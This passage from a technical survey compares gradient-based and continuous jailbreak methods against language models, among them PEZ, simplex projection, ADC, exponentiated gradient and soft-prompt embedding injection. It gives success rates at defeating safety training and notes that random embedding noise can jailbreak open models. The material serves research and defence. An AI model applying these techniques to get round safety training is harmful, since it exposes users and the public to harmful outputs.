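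Wen and colleagues took this idea from research on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Early training methods for such networks rounded the weights after every step. Later methods kept a continuous copy of the weights, updated it with gradients computed from the rounded weights, and achieved higher accuracy.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) classes PEZ as a version of projected gradient descent, but PEZ differs from the image attack in where each step starts. On images, the attacker steps from the point where they computed the gradient. PEZ steps from a different point, which the model has never processed, so even a tiny step is not guaranteed to reduce the loss. The advantage is that every loss PEZ computes is for a text that someone could type.

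Wen and colleagues mostly used PEZ for harmless tasks. In one, they optimised eight tokens to describe a given picture, using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They then passed the tokens to an image generator. For pictures from the LAION collection, the generated images had a similarity of 0.697 to the originals. A specialised tool scored 0.707, but it used about 77 tokens, a captioning model and a large bank of keywords. Free vectors optimised without rounding scored only 0.408 because they transferred poorly from CLIP to the generator.

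Prompts made of real tokens can also be reused on other language models, while free vectors can't be if the embeddings differ. When labelling film reviews, GPT-2 Large reached 93.35% accuracy with free vectors and 88.05% with PEZ. But the PEZ prompts also worked on OPT-6.7B, a larger model from another developer, raising its accuracy from 58.72% to 72.39%. PEZ has been less useful for jailbreaks, and Cakar and colleagues report that it underperformed in their tests.

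### Projected gradient descent on the simplex

Geisler and colleagues adapted the standard image attack more directly. Let X be a table with one row of V weights for each position the attacker controls. Each iteration applies

X ← Π_entropy( Π_simplex( X − α ∇L(X) ) )

The projection keeps every row on the simplex but, unlike the projection in the image attack, does not limit the distance from the original input. The attack then picks the token with the largest weight in each row, runs the model on the resulting text, and saves the best text found so far. Geisler and colleagues also replaced plain gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, and returned to the best text whenever progress stopped.

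After a gradient step, the weights of three tokens might be (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), which sum to 1.3. The simplex projection finds the closest valid mixture in L2 distance. It subtracts the same amount ψ from every weight and replaces negative results with zero:

p_j = max(w_j − ψ, 0)

The value of ψ is chosen so that the new weights sum to 1. Here ψ = 0.1, and the new weights are (0.6, 0.4, 0), which removes the third token from the mixture. The result would be the same if the third token's weight had been 0.05 or −2. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, almost all of them can fall below the threshold ψ, so the projection produces sparse mixtures without any extra rule. Dividing by the sum or applying a softmax would keep all three tokens in the mixture.

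Sparse mixtures can still be far from a single token, so Geisler and colleagues added a limit on entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread. They used the Gini index:

G(p) = 1 − Σ_j p_j²

One minus the sum of the squared token weights is 0 for a single token and 1 − 1/k for an even mixture of k tokens. For the weights (0.6, 0.4, 0), it is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48.

All mixtures of the same k tokens with the same Gini index lie at the same distance from the even mixture. A limit on the index is therefore a minimum distance:

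R = √(1 − limit − 1/k)

If a mixture is closer to the centre than R, the entropy projection moves it directly away from the centre to distance R. For the mixture (0.6, 0.4, 0), the centre is the even mixture of the two remaining tokens, (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the two mixtures differ by 0.1 in each of the first two coordinates. An entropy limit of 0.32 requires three times that distance, so the projection gives (0.8, 0.2, 0). A limit of 0.18 requires four times the distance, which gives (0.9, 0.1, 0).

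| Operation on (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) | Resulting weights | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.42, 0.35, 0.23) | 0.65 |
| Division by the sum | (0.54, 0.38, 0.08) | 0.56 |
| Simplex projection | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.48 |
| Simplex projection, then a limit of 0.32 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.32 |
| Simplex projection, then a limit of 0.18 | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.18 |
| Simplex projection, then a limit of 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

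The published pseudocode appears to reverse the comparison with R, which would leave spread-out mixtures unchanged and pull concentrated ones towards the centre. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses the method, describes the purpose as keeping the weights close to one-hot, which requires pushing spread-out mixtures away from the centre.

With more tokens, the push can move the mixture outside the simplex. Under a limit of 0.3, the mixture (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) moves to about (0.80, 0.24, −0.04). A second simplex projection removes the negative weight and gives (0.78, 0.22, 0), whose index of 0.34 is still slightly above the limit. Geisler and colleagues accept this error because the projection runs again at every iteration and eventually brings the index within the limit.

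They also relaxed the length of the text. Each position has a number m between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly the model attends to it. At m = 0 the position has no influence, so gradient descent can gradually remove or add a token by changing m. Image attacks don't need this because the number of pixels is fixed.

On Vicuna-7B, the attack succeeded on 87% of requests within 60 seconds per request, compared with 83% for GCG. Geisler and colleagues claimed that it matches GCG's strength in as little as a tenth of the time. However, they averaged their own attack's times over 25 prompts run in parallel, and they counted a success whenever the reply matched certain text patterns, which is a lenient test. In an example from Falcon-7B, the projections narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to around 10. The entropy limit contributed little. The average loss was 0.092 with the simplex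 projection alone, 0.085 with flexible length added and 0.078 with the entropy limit added as well, but the standard errors of about 0.01 are as large as these differences.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) optimised mixtures of tokens to inflate the scores of process reward models, which grade the steps of another model's reasoning. Instead of a hard limit, it used a gradually increasing penalty for weights that were not one-hot. With 100 added tokens, one model's average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954. The same method failed on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose score fell from 0.658 to 0.437.

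### ADC: from dense to sparse mixtures

A fixed limit may be too strict early in the search, when the attacker is still far from a solution, and too loose at the end. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, tied the limit to progress. Their method, ADC, allows each position about S non-zero weights, where

S = exp(number of target tokens that the model still predicts wrongly)

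With 20 wrong tokens, S is about 485 million, which is larger than any vocabulary, so the mixture is unrestricted. With three wrong tokens, S is about 20. With none, S is 1, so each position must hold a single real token. When S is not a whole number, ADC varies the limit between positions. For example, one wrong token gives S ≈ 2.72, so in a block of 20 positions, 14 may mix three tokens and the other six may mix two.

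To enforce the limit, ADC keeps the S largest weights, sets the rest to zero and divides the remaining weights by their sum. For (0.7, 0.5, 0.1) and S = 2, the result is (0.58, 0.42, 0). This is not the closest allowed point, but Hu and colleagues preferred this method because an exact projection onto sparse mixtures can take a lot of computation and may not have a unique answer.

They had a specific reason to adjust the weights directly instead of using softmax scores as GBDA does. If a is the gradient with respect to the weights z, the gradient with respect to the score of token k is

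∂L/∂θ_k = z_k (a_k − Σ_j z_j a_j)

Because of the factor z_k, a token with a weight of 0.001 receives only a thousandth of the signal, so the search can hardly bring it back, even if that token would now be useful. With direct updates, a token at zero can return as quickly as any other.

ADC takes its loop from image attacks, with a gradient step on the whole input, a correction that restores the constraint, and several random starting points. It also relies on momentum, a running average of past gradients. In tests on Llama-2-7B, removing momentum reduced the success rate from 96.2% to 4.0%, while the step size mattered far less. Hu and colleagues suggest that a single gradient is unreliable when most weights are zero. The changing limit also mattered, as success rates on the same model were 29.0%, 62.3% and 0.0% with S fixed at 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

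The paper's main comparison used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. On Llama-2-7B, ADC succeeded on 96.2% of them and GCG on 53.8%, with ADC using slightly less computation. ADC did worse than GCG when the model had to produce a given string exactly, succeeding in 32.6% of cases on Llama-2-7B compared with 41.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that ADC slows down once the loss is low, so they built a combined version that switches to GCG for the last 100 steps. It produced the exact string in 75.4% of cases, which suggests that the continuous search is good at finding a promising region and the discrete search at refining the solution within it.

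ADC has since become a starting point for automated research. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new attack algorithms by modifying more than 30 published ones and testing the results. The attacks had the harmless goal of making a model output ten randomly chosen tokens. The best algorithm from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 combined two modified versions of ADC. The agent also tried ADC with signed steps, which work well on images, but the loss on Qwen2.5-7B was 10.65, compared with 0.54 for ADC with a modified gradient. The signed version had no further tuning, so this is only weak evidence against it. But the result fits what Hu and colleagues found about momentum, since a signed step discards the size of each gradient entry and moves all the weights in a row by the same amount, including those of thousands of irrelevant tokens.

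### Exponentiated gradient descent

All the projections above repair weights after a step has broken the rules. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, used an update that can't produce a negative weight in the first place. Exponentiated gradient descent, which Kivinen and Warmuth introduced in 1997 for other learning problems, multiplies each weight instead of subtracting from it:

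x_j ← x_j · exp(−η ∂L/∂x_j) / Z

Z is the sum of all the new values, so dividing by it makes them sum to 1. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gradient is (1, 0, −1) and η is 0.69. The three factors are then close to 1/2, 1 and 2, and multiplying the weights by them gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.2). Dividing by the sum, 0.8, gives (0.375, 0.375, 0.25). This division is also a projection, because it finds the valid mixture closest to the new values in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions. The simplex projection uses L2 distance instead.

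The multiplicative update never makes a positive weight exactly zero, so the method loses the automatic sparsity of the simplex projection. A token with a tiny weight also needs several steps to recover, but it recovers more easily than under softmax scores because the update changes the logarithm of each weight by −η times its gradient, however small the weight is.

To move the mixtures towards single tokens, Biswas and colleagues added two terms to the loss. One is the negative logarithm of the largest weight in each row, which falls as that weight approaches 1. The other is an entropy term that, as they write it, falls as the weights spread out. The two terms therefore conflict, and for a mixture of two tokens their sum is lowest at weights of about 78% and 22%, not at a single token. Biswas and colleagues report that the largest weights rose markedly when they included both terms, but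 they did not test the terms separately. Like Geisler and colleagues, they convert the mixture to text at every step by taking the token with the largest weight in each row, and keep the best text.

They also prove that, with small enough steps, the basic update converges to a point where the loss has no downhill direction. The proof assumes a smooth loss, which excludes models with certain common components, and it doesn't cover the version they ran, which uses Adam. Even where the proof applies, the search may end at a mixture that doesn't correspond to any text.

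In their own comparison, Biswas and colleagues found that exponentiated gradient descent had the highest overall success rate on all five open chatbots they tested, using 50 harmful requests from each of four test sets. It reached 60.0% on Mistral-7B, ahead of GCG at 49.5% and projected gradient descent at 46.0%. On Llama-2-7B the rates were 20.5%, 13.5% and 8.5%, in the same order. These rates are far below those in the ADC paper, partly because two separate models had to judge each reply harmful, one of them with a demanding threshold. Every method got the same number of iterations, which favours GCG because each of its iterations takes much more computation. But Biswas and colleagues had to write their own version of projected gradient descent because the original code was not public, which may partly explain its low scores.

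## Turning mixtures back into text, and how the methods compare

Every attack that optimises mixtures or free vectors has to end with real tokens, and the resulting text can do much worse than the continuous solution. The difference is the rounding gap:

gap = L(rounded text) − L(continuous solution)

In the previous section's two-token example, with embeddings −1 and +1 and the loss e², the even mixture has a loss of 0 and either token a loss of 1, so the gap is 1. More generally, a mixture with weight w on the token at +1 has the embedding 2w − 1, and its gap is

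1 − (2w − 1)² = 4w(1 − w)

This gap is exactly twice the mixture's Gini index. Limiting the index to 0.18, which allows weights of 0.9 and 0.1, therefore keeps the gap at or below 0.36. But the smaller gap doesn't help the attacker, because the limit only raises the loss of the mixture, while the loss of the text stays at 1.

No rounding rule could do better here, because every text has the same loss. In other cases a good text exists and rounding misses it. Suppose the text has two positions, each of which can hold the token +1 or −1, and the loss is (e₁ + e₂)². A search that stops at (0.1, 0.1) has a loss of 0.04. Rounding each vector to the nearest token puts +1 in both positions, which gives a loss of 4, although +1 followed by −1 gives a loss of 0. The best token for one position depends on the token in the other, and rounding each position separately ignores this.

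A large gap can therefore mean either that the vocabulary contains no suitable tokens or that rounding selected poor ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* uses free vectors as an upper bound on what real tokens could achieve. This use is sound, but a token search that falls short of the bound may still have found the best possible text.

Even after an attack chooses a token for every position, the model may receive different tokens, because the user submits text and the tokenizer may split it differently. For example, if an attack selects "ban" followed by "ana" and the vocabulary also contains "banana", the model may receive one token instead of two. In *TROPT*, a software library of text attacks, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) run GCG and several of its variants with a filter that rejects candidates that change in this way.

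### A single vector that fails after rounding

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, studied the gap in its simplest form, with one free vector. They worked with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. They placed the vector before a maths problem and optimised it to make the model continue with a word such as "Wait" or "But" whenever it finished a step. On 50 school-level problems, R1-Llama, a model with 8 billion parameters, kept reasoning until it reached the 4,000-token limit every time with the vector, and 2% of the time without it.

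When Zhang and colleagues replaced the optimised vector with the nearest token embedding, the loss returned to about its level before optimisation. They explain that rounding fails when the projection error exceeds the tolerance. The projection error is the distance from the vector to the token embedding that replaces it, and the tolerance is how far the vector can move before the attack stops working.

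They gauged the tolerance indirectly. From different random seeds, they trained two working vectors, e₁ and e₂, and tested points on the straight line between them:

e(α) = (1 − α) e₁ + α e₂, with α from 0 to 1

The loss was low at both ends of the line and fairly stable near them, so small movements along it did not break the attack. When they rounded each point on the line to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at the two ends. This is good evidence that the nearest tokens lie outside the region where the attack works. It is weaker evidence of how much movement the attack tolerates, because the line runs from one working vector to another, and the attack might fail much sooner in the direction of a token.

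An attacker could try to make the vector tolerate larger changes by adding noise during optimisation, which should favour vectors whose neighbours also work. Zhang and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the vector at every training step. The optimisation still converged with noise of 0.2, about ten times the standard deviation of the values in the model's embedding table (about 0.02). However, the attack still failed after rounding at every noise level they tried.

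This result is puzzling because the noise was so large. R1-Llama's embeddings have 4,096 coordinates, so noise of 0.2 in each coordinate typically moves a vector by 0.2 × √4096 = 12.8, while a typical token embedding is only about 1.3 long. One possible explanation, which Zhang and colleagues also suspected, is that the vector had drifted far from every token, since nothing limited its length. Random noise may also be a mild test, as it was for Szegedy and colleagues' digit classifier. Moving the vector to the nearest token, by contrast, is a non-random change that removes whatever the optimisation had added.

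To stop the vector from drifting, Zhang and colleagues also rounded it every 300 steps and resumed training from the token. The loss fell between roundings but jumped back up at each one, and the jumps did not shrink. Using other distance measures or reducing the number of dimensions before rounding did not help. With ten vectors instead of one, the attack recovered faster after each rounding, but the jumps remained large. PEZ might have given different results, because it computes every gradient at a rounded text and never discards the free vectors.

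These experiments don't show whether any single token would have worked. R1-Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, which is few enough to compute the loss for each one. But the rounding experiments tested only the tokens nearest to the trained vectors. Zhang and colleagues eventually replaced a token's entry in the embedding table with their vector, which requires control of the model.

### Asking the model to translate its own vectors

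Nearest-token rounding assumes that vectors close together have similar effects. A language model can instead describe a set of vectors in words. Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested this on a harmless puzzle in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B a hidden instruction to love a certain animal and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then tried to recover the instruction from the numbers alone by searching for the prompt that made the numbers most probable.

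In this task, the vocabulary is not the obstacle. If s* is the original instruction, the expected loss of any other prompt s is

L(s) = H + D( p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s) )

H is the randomness of the number sequences themselves, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's outputs under the two prompts. D is never negative and equals zero when s = s*, so on average no input can beat the original instruction, not even free vectors. Any remaining shortfall comes from the search or from rounding. (The formula assumes unfiltered outputs, whereas the experiment kept only correctly formatted ones.)

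The SALVE method optimises 128 free vectors in place of the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model writes the answer one sentence at a time, and SALVE keeps the versions that best predict the numbers.

| Prompt | Loss on held-out number sequences | Recovered prompts that name the animal |
|---|---|---|
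| Original instruction | 0.410 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.461 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | – |

The sentence-by-sentence search contributed little. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts instead took the best of an equal number of complete answers, the loss was 0.441 and 18 of the 20 prompts again named the animal. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the model translate the vectors. But this test favored translation because the solution was a readable instruction, and the vectors that an attack finds may have no readable equivalent.

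GBDA and projected gradient descent, the two relaxations, predicted the numbers slightly better than GCG, but all three methods produced gibberish. Each had at least as much computation as SALVE, though the three amounts may have differed.

### Fourteen methods with the same budget

A fair comparison has to account for how much computation one step of each method takes, because the amounts differ greatly. *TROPT* and *Claudini* both use a standard estimate, which counts two operations per model parameter and token for a forward pass and four for a backward pass. By this estimate, a GCG step that computes one gradient and checks 512 candidates takes as much computation as 515 forward passes. A PEZ step takes as much as about three, and a GBDA step that averages the gradient over ten random draws takes as much as about 30. The computation for 500 steps of GCG is therefore enough for roughly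 86,000 steps of PEZ or 8,600 of GBDA.

Ben-Tov and Sharif gave each of 14 methods up to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per run, about as many as one standard GCG run uses. The targets were four open chatbots with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each method attacked each chatbot using 15 harmful requests, with three random starting points per request, for a total of 45 runs per chatbot. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods in each run by the lowest loss reached, then averaged the ranks. A difference of more than 1.48 in average rank is statistically significant.

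PAL, a variant of GCG that samples candidates slightly differently, came first with an average rank of about 3. MAC, a variant that averages gradients over successive steps, followed at 3.5, and standard GCG at 4.5. GBDA, PEZ and two beam searches ranked lower, although some of the methods that did poorly stopped after using less than a tenth of their budget. HotFlip, which never checks the true loss, was significantly worse than every other method.

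The benchmark also includes the experiment missing from earlier tests of whether GCG needs gradients. RAL replaces PAL's gradient with random numbers, so it draws candidates at random and chooses among them using only the true loss. Its average rank was about 5, not statistically different from GCG's. A search without gradients can therefore match GCG with the same compute, partly because it skips the backward pass.

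Gradients can still help. PAL ranked about two places above RAL, a statistically significant difference, but some of that gap may come from PAL checking 128 candidates per step while RAL checks 32.

The ranking held up in several further tests. It agreed closely with a ranking by actual jailbreak success (a correlation of 0.90) and with the ranking at one third of the budget (0.98), but only moderately with the ranking at one thirtieth (0.58). Ben-Tov and Sharif also repeated the comparison on models that search engines use to match passages to queries. There, the attacker added tokens to a passage to move its embedding close to those of chosen queries. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the original.

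For relaxations, however, the evidence is narrow. The comparison included only GBDA and PEZ, not projected gradient descent on the simplex or ADC. Both ran with their published settings. GBDA kept its temperature fixed, so the result doesn't cover Soft-GCG, which lowers the temperature as it runs. The listed settings for GBDA and PEZ include no check for text that the tokenizer would split differently. This gives them more freedom than GCG, so the missing check is unlikely to explain their low ranks.

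### Random targets

*Claudini* partly fills this gap by running 33 published methods on the task of making a model output ten random tokens. Each method controlled 15 input tokens, with no other text in the input, and could use up to 10¹⁷ operations. Because the targets are random, an attack can't exploit their meaning. The table shows the average loss per target token on targets not used to develop or tune the methods. PGD stands for projected gradient descent on the simplex.

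| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GBDA | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| ADC, tuned | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
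| I-GCG, tuned (best earlier method) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent-designed descendant of ADC | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

A loss of 4.43 means the model typically gives each target token a probability of about 1 in 84. At 1.85, the probability is about 1 in 6, and at 11 it is about 1 in 60,000. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss between 10.4 and 12.5, depending on the vocabulary's size. GBDA and PEZ therefore made almost no progress on most of these models.

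Suitable texts did exist, since 15 input tokens leave enough room for the ten target tokens. GPT-5.5, one of the AI agents that designed new attacks for the study, used this by starting its search from the target, and reduced the loss on Qwen2.5-7B to 0.04. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it doesn't measure how well a method searches. But the result shows that the vocabulary isn't the reason for the high losses in the table, at least on that model.

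The six relaxations in the ranking finished 9th, 10th, 24th, 25th, 32nd and 33rd. Searches over real tokens also varied widely. I-GCG with only its gradient-scaling component averaged a loss of 3.23, the lowest before tuning, while Faster-GCG averaged about 10.8. TAO-Attack averaged 3.26 even without its special loss function, and ordinary GCG matched that after tuning. The gradient-free searches in this benchmark, which did not include RAL, all averaged above 10.

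PGD and ADC have nearly the same average loss as GCG but very different results on individual models. Untuned ADC had the lowest loss of any method on Gemma-2-2B but did worse than GCG on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. Tuning ADC's settings with an automated 100-trial search on Qwen2.5-7B lowered its loss on that model but raised it so much on Llama-2-7B that its average rose from 4.47 to 6.03. ADC was still the only relaxation among the 12 best methods after tuning.

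The agent-designed method's results also varied by model. It averaged 1.85, well below the 2.51 of I-GCG, the best of the tuned earlier methods, which modifies the gradients that GCG uses. But on Llama-2-7B it did worse than ordinary GCG, even though Claude had used that model during development. The improvement was greatest on Qwen2.5-7B and extended to Llama-3-8B, which Claude had not used during development.

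### Why the route to a single token matters

The agents made few changes to ADC. The main one shrinks the gradients that pass back through each layer's own computation. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running total, so gradients also have a direct path back through that total. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 arrived at this combination separately, but both started from a library that contained ADC and the gradient modification.

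When Claude made the same modification to PGD without further tuning, the loss in development runs on Qwen2.5-7B was 8.66, compared with 0.54 for tuned ADC. The gradient modification alone therefore doesn't make every relaxation strong.

Claude also tried two replacements for ADC's rule of tying sparsity to progress. The first set each position's sparsity from its entropy and reached a loss of 12.1. The second ran the model on rounded tokens and applied the resulting gradients to the mixtures, much as PEZ does with free vectors, while gradually changing the temperature. It reached a loss of 11.9. Both losses are close to those of GBDA and PEZ on the same model, even though the rest of the algorithm came from ADC. Claude ran each version only once, without tuning, so better settings might have lowered the losses.

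The two benchmarks together give no reason to favour or reject relaxation as such. GBDA and PEZ did badly in both, but PGD and ADC matched GCG in the one that included them. PGD and ADC run the model on mixtures and can set unwanted weights to exactly zero, whereas GBDA's weights never reach zero and PEZ never gives the model a mixture. ADC's collapse under other sparsity rules suggests this difference matters. PGD and ADC also convert their mixtures to text at every step and save the best result, while GBDA, as Ben-Tov and Sharif ran it, drew its texts only at the end. Neither benchmark tests these features separately.

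The same procedure can also succeed on one model and fail on another. In *Reward Under Attack*, the method that quadrupled one grading model's average score raised Skywork-7B's only from 0.287 to 0.352 at best.

Both benchmarks used open models with at most 26 billion parameters and, except in the gradient-free searches, gave the attacker full access to the weights. An attacker without this access would need the text to transfer to another model. *Claudini* also removed components designed for jailbreaking. PGD, for example, normally gives the first target token five times the weight of the others, because the first word of a reply often decides whether a chatbot complies. *Claudini* weighted all ten tokens equally, so its result for PGD may understate the method's strength as a jailbreak.

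The ranking also depends on the task. GBDA beat GCG at recovering hidden instructions, and PEZ beat GCG at finding prompts that reproduce a given picture. In the picture experiments, *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* found that GCG and random search performed about equally well. Both improved faster than PEZ at first, but PEZ overtook them within the first 100 of its 3,000 steps.

One possible reason is that these tasks reward partial success, while jailbreaks and random targets require the model to produce a particular string. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* argues that the final conversion to text "discards precision accumulated during optimization", which would matter most when the output has to match exactly. ADC's slow progress at low losses fits this explanation. But the ranking of the methods hardly changed when Ben-Tov and Sharif tested them on moving a passage's embedding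 closer to a set of queries, a task that also rewards partial success.

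## Attacks that stay continuous: injected embeddings and images

Continuous attacks on text often fail at the rounding step, but some attackers can skip it. Someone who runs an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can bypass the embedding lookup and feed the model any vectors. A user who uploads a picture to a model that accepts images also controls a continuous input of hundreds of thousands of colour values. Injecting vectors requires a copy of the model, while uploading a picture may require only an account.

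### Feeding vectors to an open-weight model

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked four open 7-billion-parameter models, including Llama-2 and Vicuna. They left the embeddings of the harmful request unchanged, because altering them risked degrading the reply, and added extra vectors after them. They then used gradient descent to adjust all the added vectors at once, with no limit on how far each could move, to make the start of a compliant reply more probable. Of the five optimisers they tested, the signed gradient step used in image attacks was the most stable.

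When vectors were optimised separately for each request, the attack succeeded on every request in almost every configuration, and the lowest rate was 99.4%. A request counted as a success if any reply during the optimisation contained no refusal phrase. When Schwinn and colleagues judged only the reply at the first step that triggered the target text, the rate in one configuration was 68.5%. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates for GCG of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B.

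The difference in computation was much larger. Optimizing the vectors to produce the target text took nine iterations on average. Schwinn and colleagues reported a speed-up of four orders of magnitude over comparable token attacks.

The absence of a refusal phrase is weak evidence of harm, because meaningless replies can lack one too. A separate toxicity classifier rated replies from all of the four models except Vicuna as significantly more toxic under attack. Neither measure shows whether the replies were accurate enough to be useful.

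A person with the weights could also remove the safety training by fine-tuning the model. Schwinn and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a single set of vectors optimised on 130 requests, and tested both on the remaining three quarters of the dataset. Fine-tuning Llama-2 for 50 iterations gave a success rate of 88.8%. The vectors matched this after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, using less memory. Longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap, but someone with the weights clearly has at least two ways around the safety training that take little compute.

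An attacker may not even need gradients. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey (2026) added random Gaussian noise to the prompt's embeddings and got every model tested to give unsafe replies to every request in JailbreakBench. The first success on a new prompt typically came within a minute.

This seems to conflict with Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise did far less damage to a digit classifier than adversarial changes. But they measured average accuracy under noise, whereas a jailbreaker can keep drawing noise until one reply is harmful. If each draw independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k draws is

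1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that refuses almost every noisy copy of a request can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If the model complies with each copy with probability p = 2%, the chance that it complies with at least one of 200 independent draws is about 98%.

### What a successful injection proves

If no sequence of vectors could make a model comply, no text of the same length could either, which is one reason to train models on perturbed embeddings. But vectors that do make a model comply may stop working when they are rounded to text, as Zhang and colleagues' single vector did.

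A company that offers a model through a text interface does the embedding lookup itself, so its users cannot submit vectors. A successful injection into an open copy shows that the model can still produce harmful replies, but not whether any prompt would elicit them.

The vectors are also specific to the model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel:

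(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Any change to the input x therefore affects both networks equally. But adding a vector δ to the internal representation changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first output rises by 1 and the second doesn't change. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network changes the second's output by, on average, about 1.2% as much as the first's, and is equally likely to move it in the intended direction or the opposite one.

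Real models differ by more than a rotation, but experiments support the prediction. Gupta and colleagues optimised vectors on one language model and injected them into others with embeddings of the same size. The vectors mostly did not increase harmful output, though the optimisation was unstable even on the original model. They did transfer consistently among 13 versions of one Llama-3 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time. These versions' internal vectors for the same text had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 between independently developed models. Someone who holds the weights could therefore probably reuse one set of vectors on many fine-tuned versions of a popular open model.

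### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Injected vectors can also test unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. Schwinn and colleagues used a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The original model answered 34.5% of 55 questions about the books correctly, and the unlearned one 3.6%. They optimised vectors to make the model begin its reply with an affirmative opening that did not contain the answer, so any correct answer had to come from the model itself.

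The best configuration recovered 30.9% of the answers. A question counted as answered if the correct answer appeared in any of several attempts, including text decoded from the model's intermediate layers. With only the final layer's output, the best rate was 25.5%. Sampling 100 replies to each question, with no injected vectors, recovered 27.8%. The attack therefore added little to the evidence that the knowledge was still there, although combining it with sampling raised the total to 38.2%. The original model scored 34.5%, but with only one attempt per question.

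Using more vectors lowered the success rate from 25.5% with one vector to 16.4% with 20, when all questions shared the same set of vectors and only the final layer's output was used. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where the vectors become very good at producing the target phrase but don't help the model answer the question.

In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that injected vectors can make a model output almost anything. They optimised vectors to make Llama-2 output complete answers about fictional writers from the TOFU benchmark. This took an average of 3.07 vectors per answer before the model was trained on the facts, 2.95 after training, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning, depending on which of seven methods was used. None of these differences was statistically significant,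 so the number of vectors required cannot be used to tell whether a model has learned or unlearned the facts.

They also made models output random strings, which were almost certainly not in the training data. One vector was enough for 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. This is possible because a vector can hold much more information than a token. With 94 possible characters, a random string of 150 carries about 983 bits, and a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold that much even at one bit per number. A token from Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 15 bits, so specifying a typical string of this kind would take at least 66 real tokens.

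This objection is decisive against tests that optimise towards the answer, because the vectors can supply it. It is weaker against Schwinn and colleagues' test, whose target phrases left the answer out. But a model that is encouraged to answer confidently and given many attempts will sometimes guess correctly. Comparing it with a model that never saw the facts, as Chen and colleagues did, would show how often this happens, but Schwinn and colleagues compared their unlearned model only with the original, which had seen the facts.

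### Pictures as a continuous input

A vision-language model accepts both images and text. In a common design, an image encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a small network called the projector converts them to the size of token embeddings. The language model processes these vectors alongside the text embeddings. A user can therefore use an image to give the model vectors that no text would produce, but only ones that the encoder and projector can generate. Gradients pass from the reply back to the pixels, so projected gradient descent works as it does on an image classifier.

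*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) compared this route with the text attacks available in June 2023. Each text attack could use up to 30 tokens to make a chatbot output a short toxic phrase. On Vicuna, a token search called ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%.

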